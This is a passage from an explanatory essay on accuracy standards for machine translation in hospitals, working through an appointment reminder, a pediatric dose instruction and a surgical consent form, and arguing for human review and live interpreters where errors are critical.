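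Human translators might also fail a strict accuracy standard. It would be unreasonable to reject software for an error rate that hospitals accept from professionals, so evaluators should test both on the same texts and count critical errors the same way. But in a language with few good medical translators, only matching their accuracy would be a low standard. A better standard would require the software to match qualified translators and also keep its rate of critical errors below a fixed limit.

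Testing each language separately would cost a lot, and developers might drop the languages with the fewest speakers. This is probably the strongest practical objection to requiring tools to pass an accuracy test in each language before use. A hospital can reasonably refuse a tool that is dangerous in Dinka, but it would then have to pay for an interpreter or leave Dinka speakers without language help.

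### A reminder, a dose and a consent form

A hospital might text a patient, "Your appointment is on Tuesday, May 12, at 3:15 p.m." A wrong date could make the patient miss the appointment, so whether the message is critical to "meaningful access" is arguable. The hospital can avoid the problem by having a translator prepare the sentence once in each language and using ordinary software to insert the date and time. For a language without a prepared sentence, an unreviewed machine translation seems acceptable if a program checks that the numbers match and the message includes a warning and the clinic's telephone number. If the message also includes "do not eat after midnight", it becomes a medical instruction and needs a stricter standard.

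"Give 5 mL twice a day for 10 days" is short and simple, but accuracy is essential, so the health-care rule requires a translator to review the translation. A translation should fail if it gets the drug, amount, frequency or duration wrong, or drops a "not", however good the rest of the leaflet is. Hospitals could again use prepared sentences for common prescriptions. When they have to translate a new instruction at night, a telephone interpreter can read it to the parent, who can then show the nurse the dose on a syringe. Showing the dose tests whether the parent understood the amount, which a translation score doesn't measure.

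A surgical consent form can meet all three conditions for human review, because it affects the patient's rights, has to be accurate and usually contains technical language. Even a perfect written translation would not be enough, because patients also need to ask questions. HHS expects the interpreter to make sure that the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment. The patient should understand the operation as well as an English-speaking patient who has discussed it with the surgeon. A hospital should therefore use both a form that a qualified translator has checked and a live interpreter.

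"Better than nothing" is a particularly bad argument for machine-translated consent. For a planned operation, the alternative is usually to wait for an interpreter, and in a true emergency, doctors can generally treat a patient who is unable to consent. A signature on a mistranslated form may be worse than no signature, because the patient appears to have agreed to something they never understood, whereas staff who see a blank form know they still have to ask.
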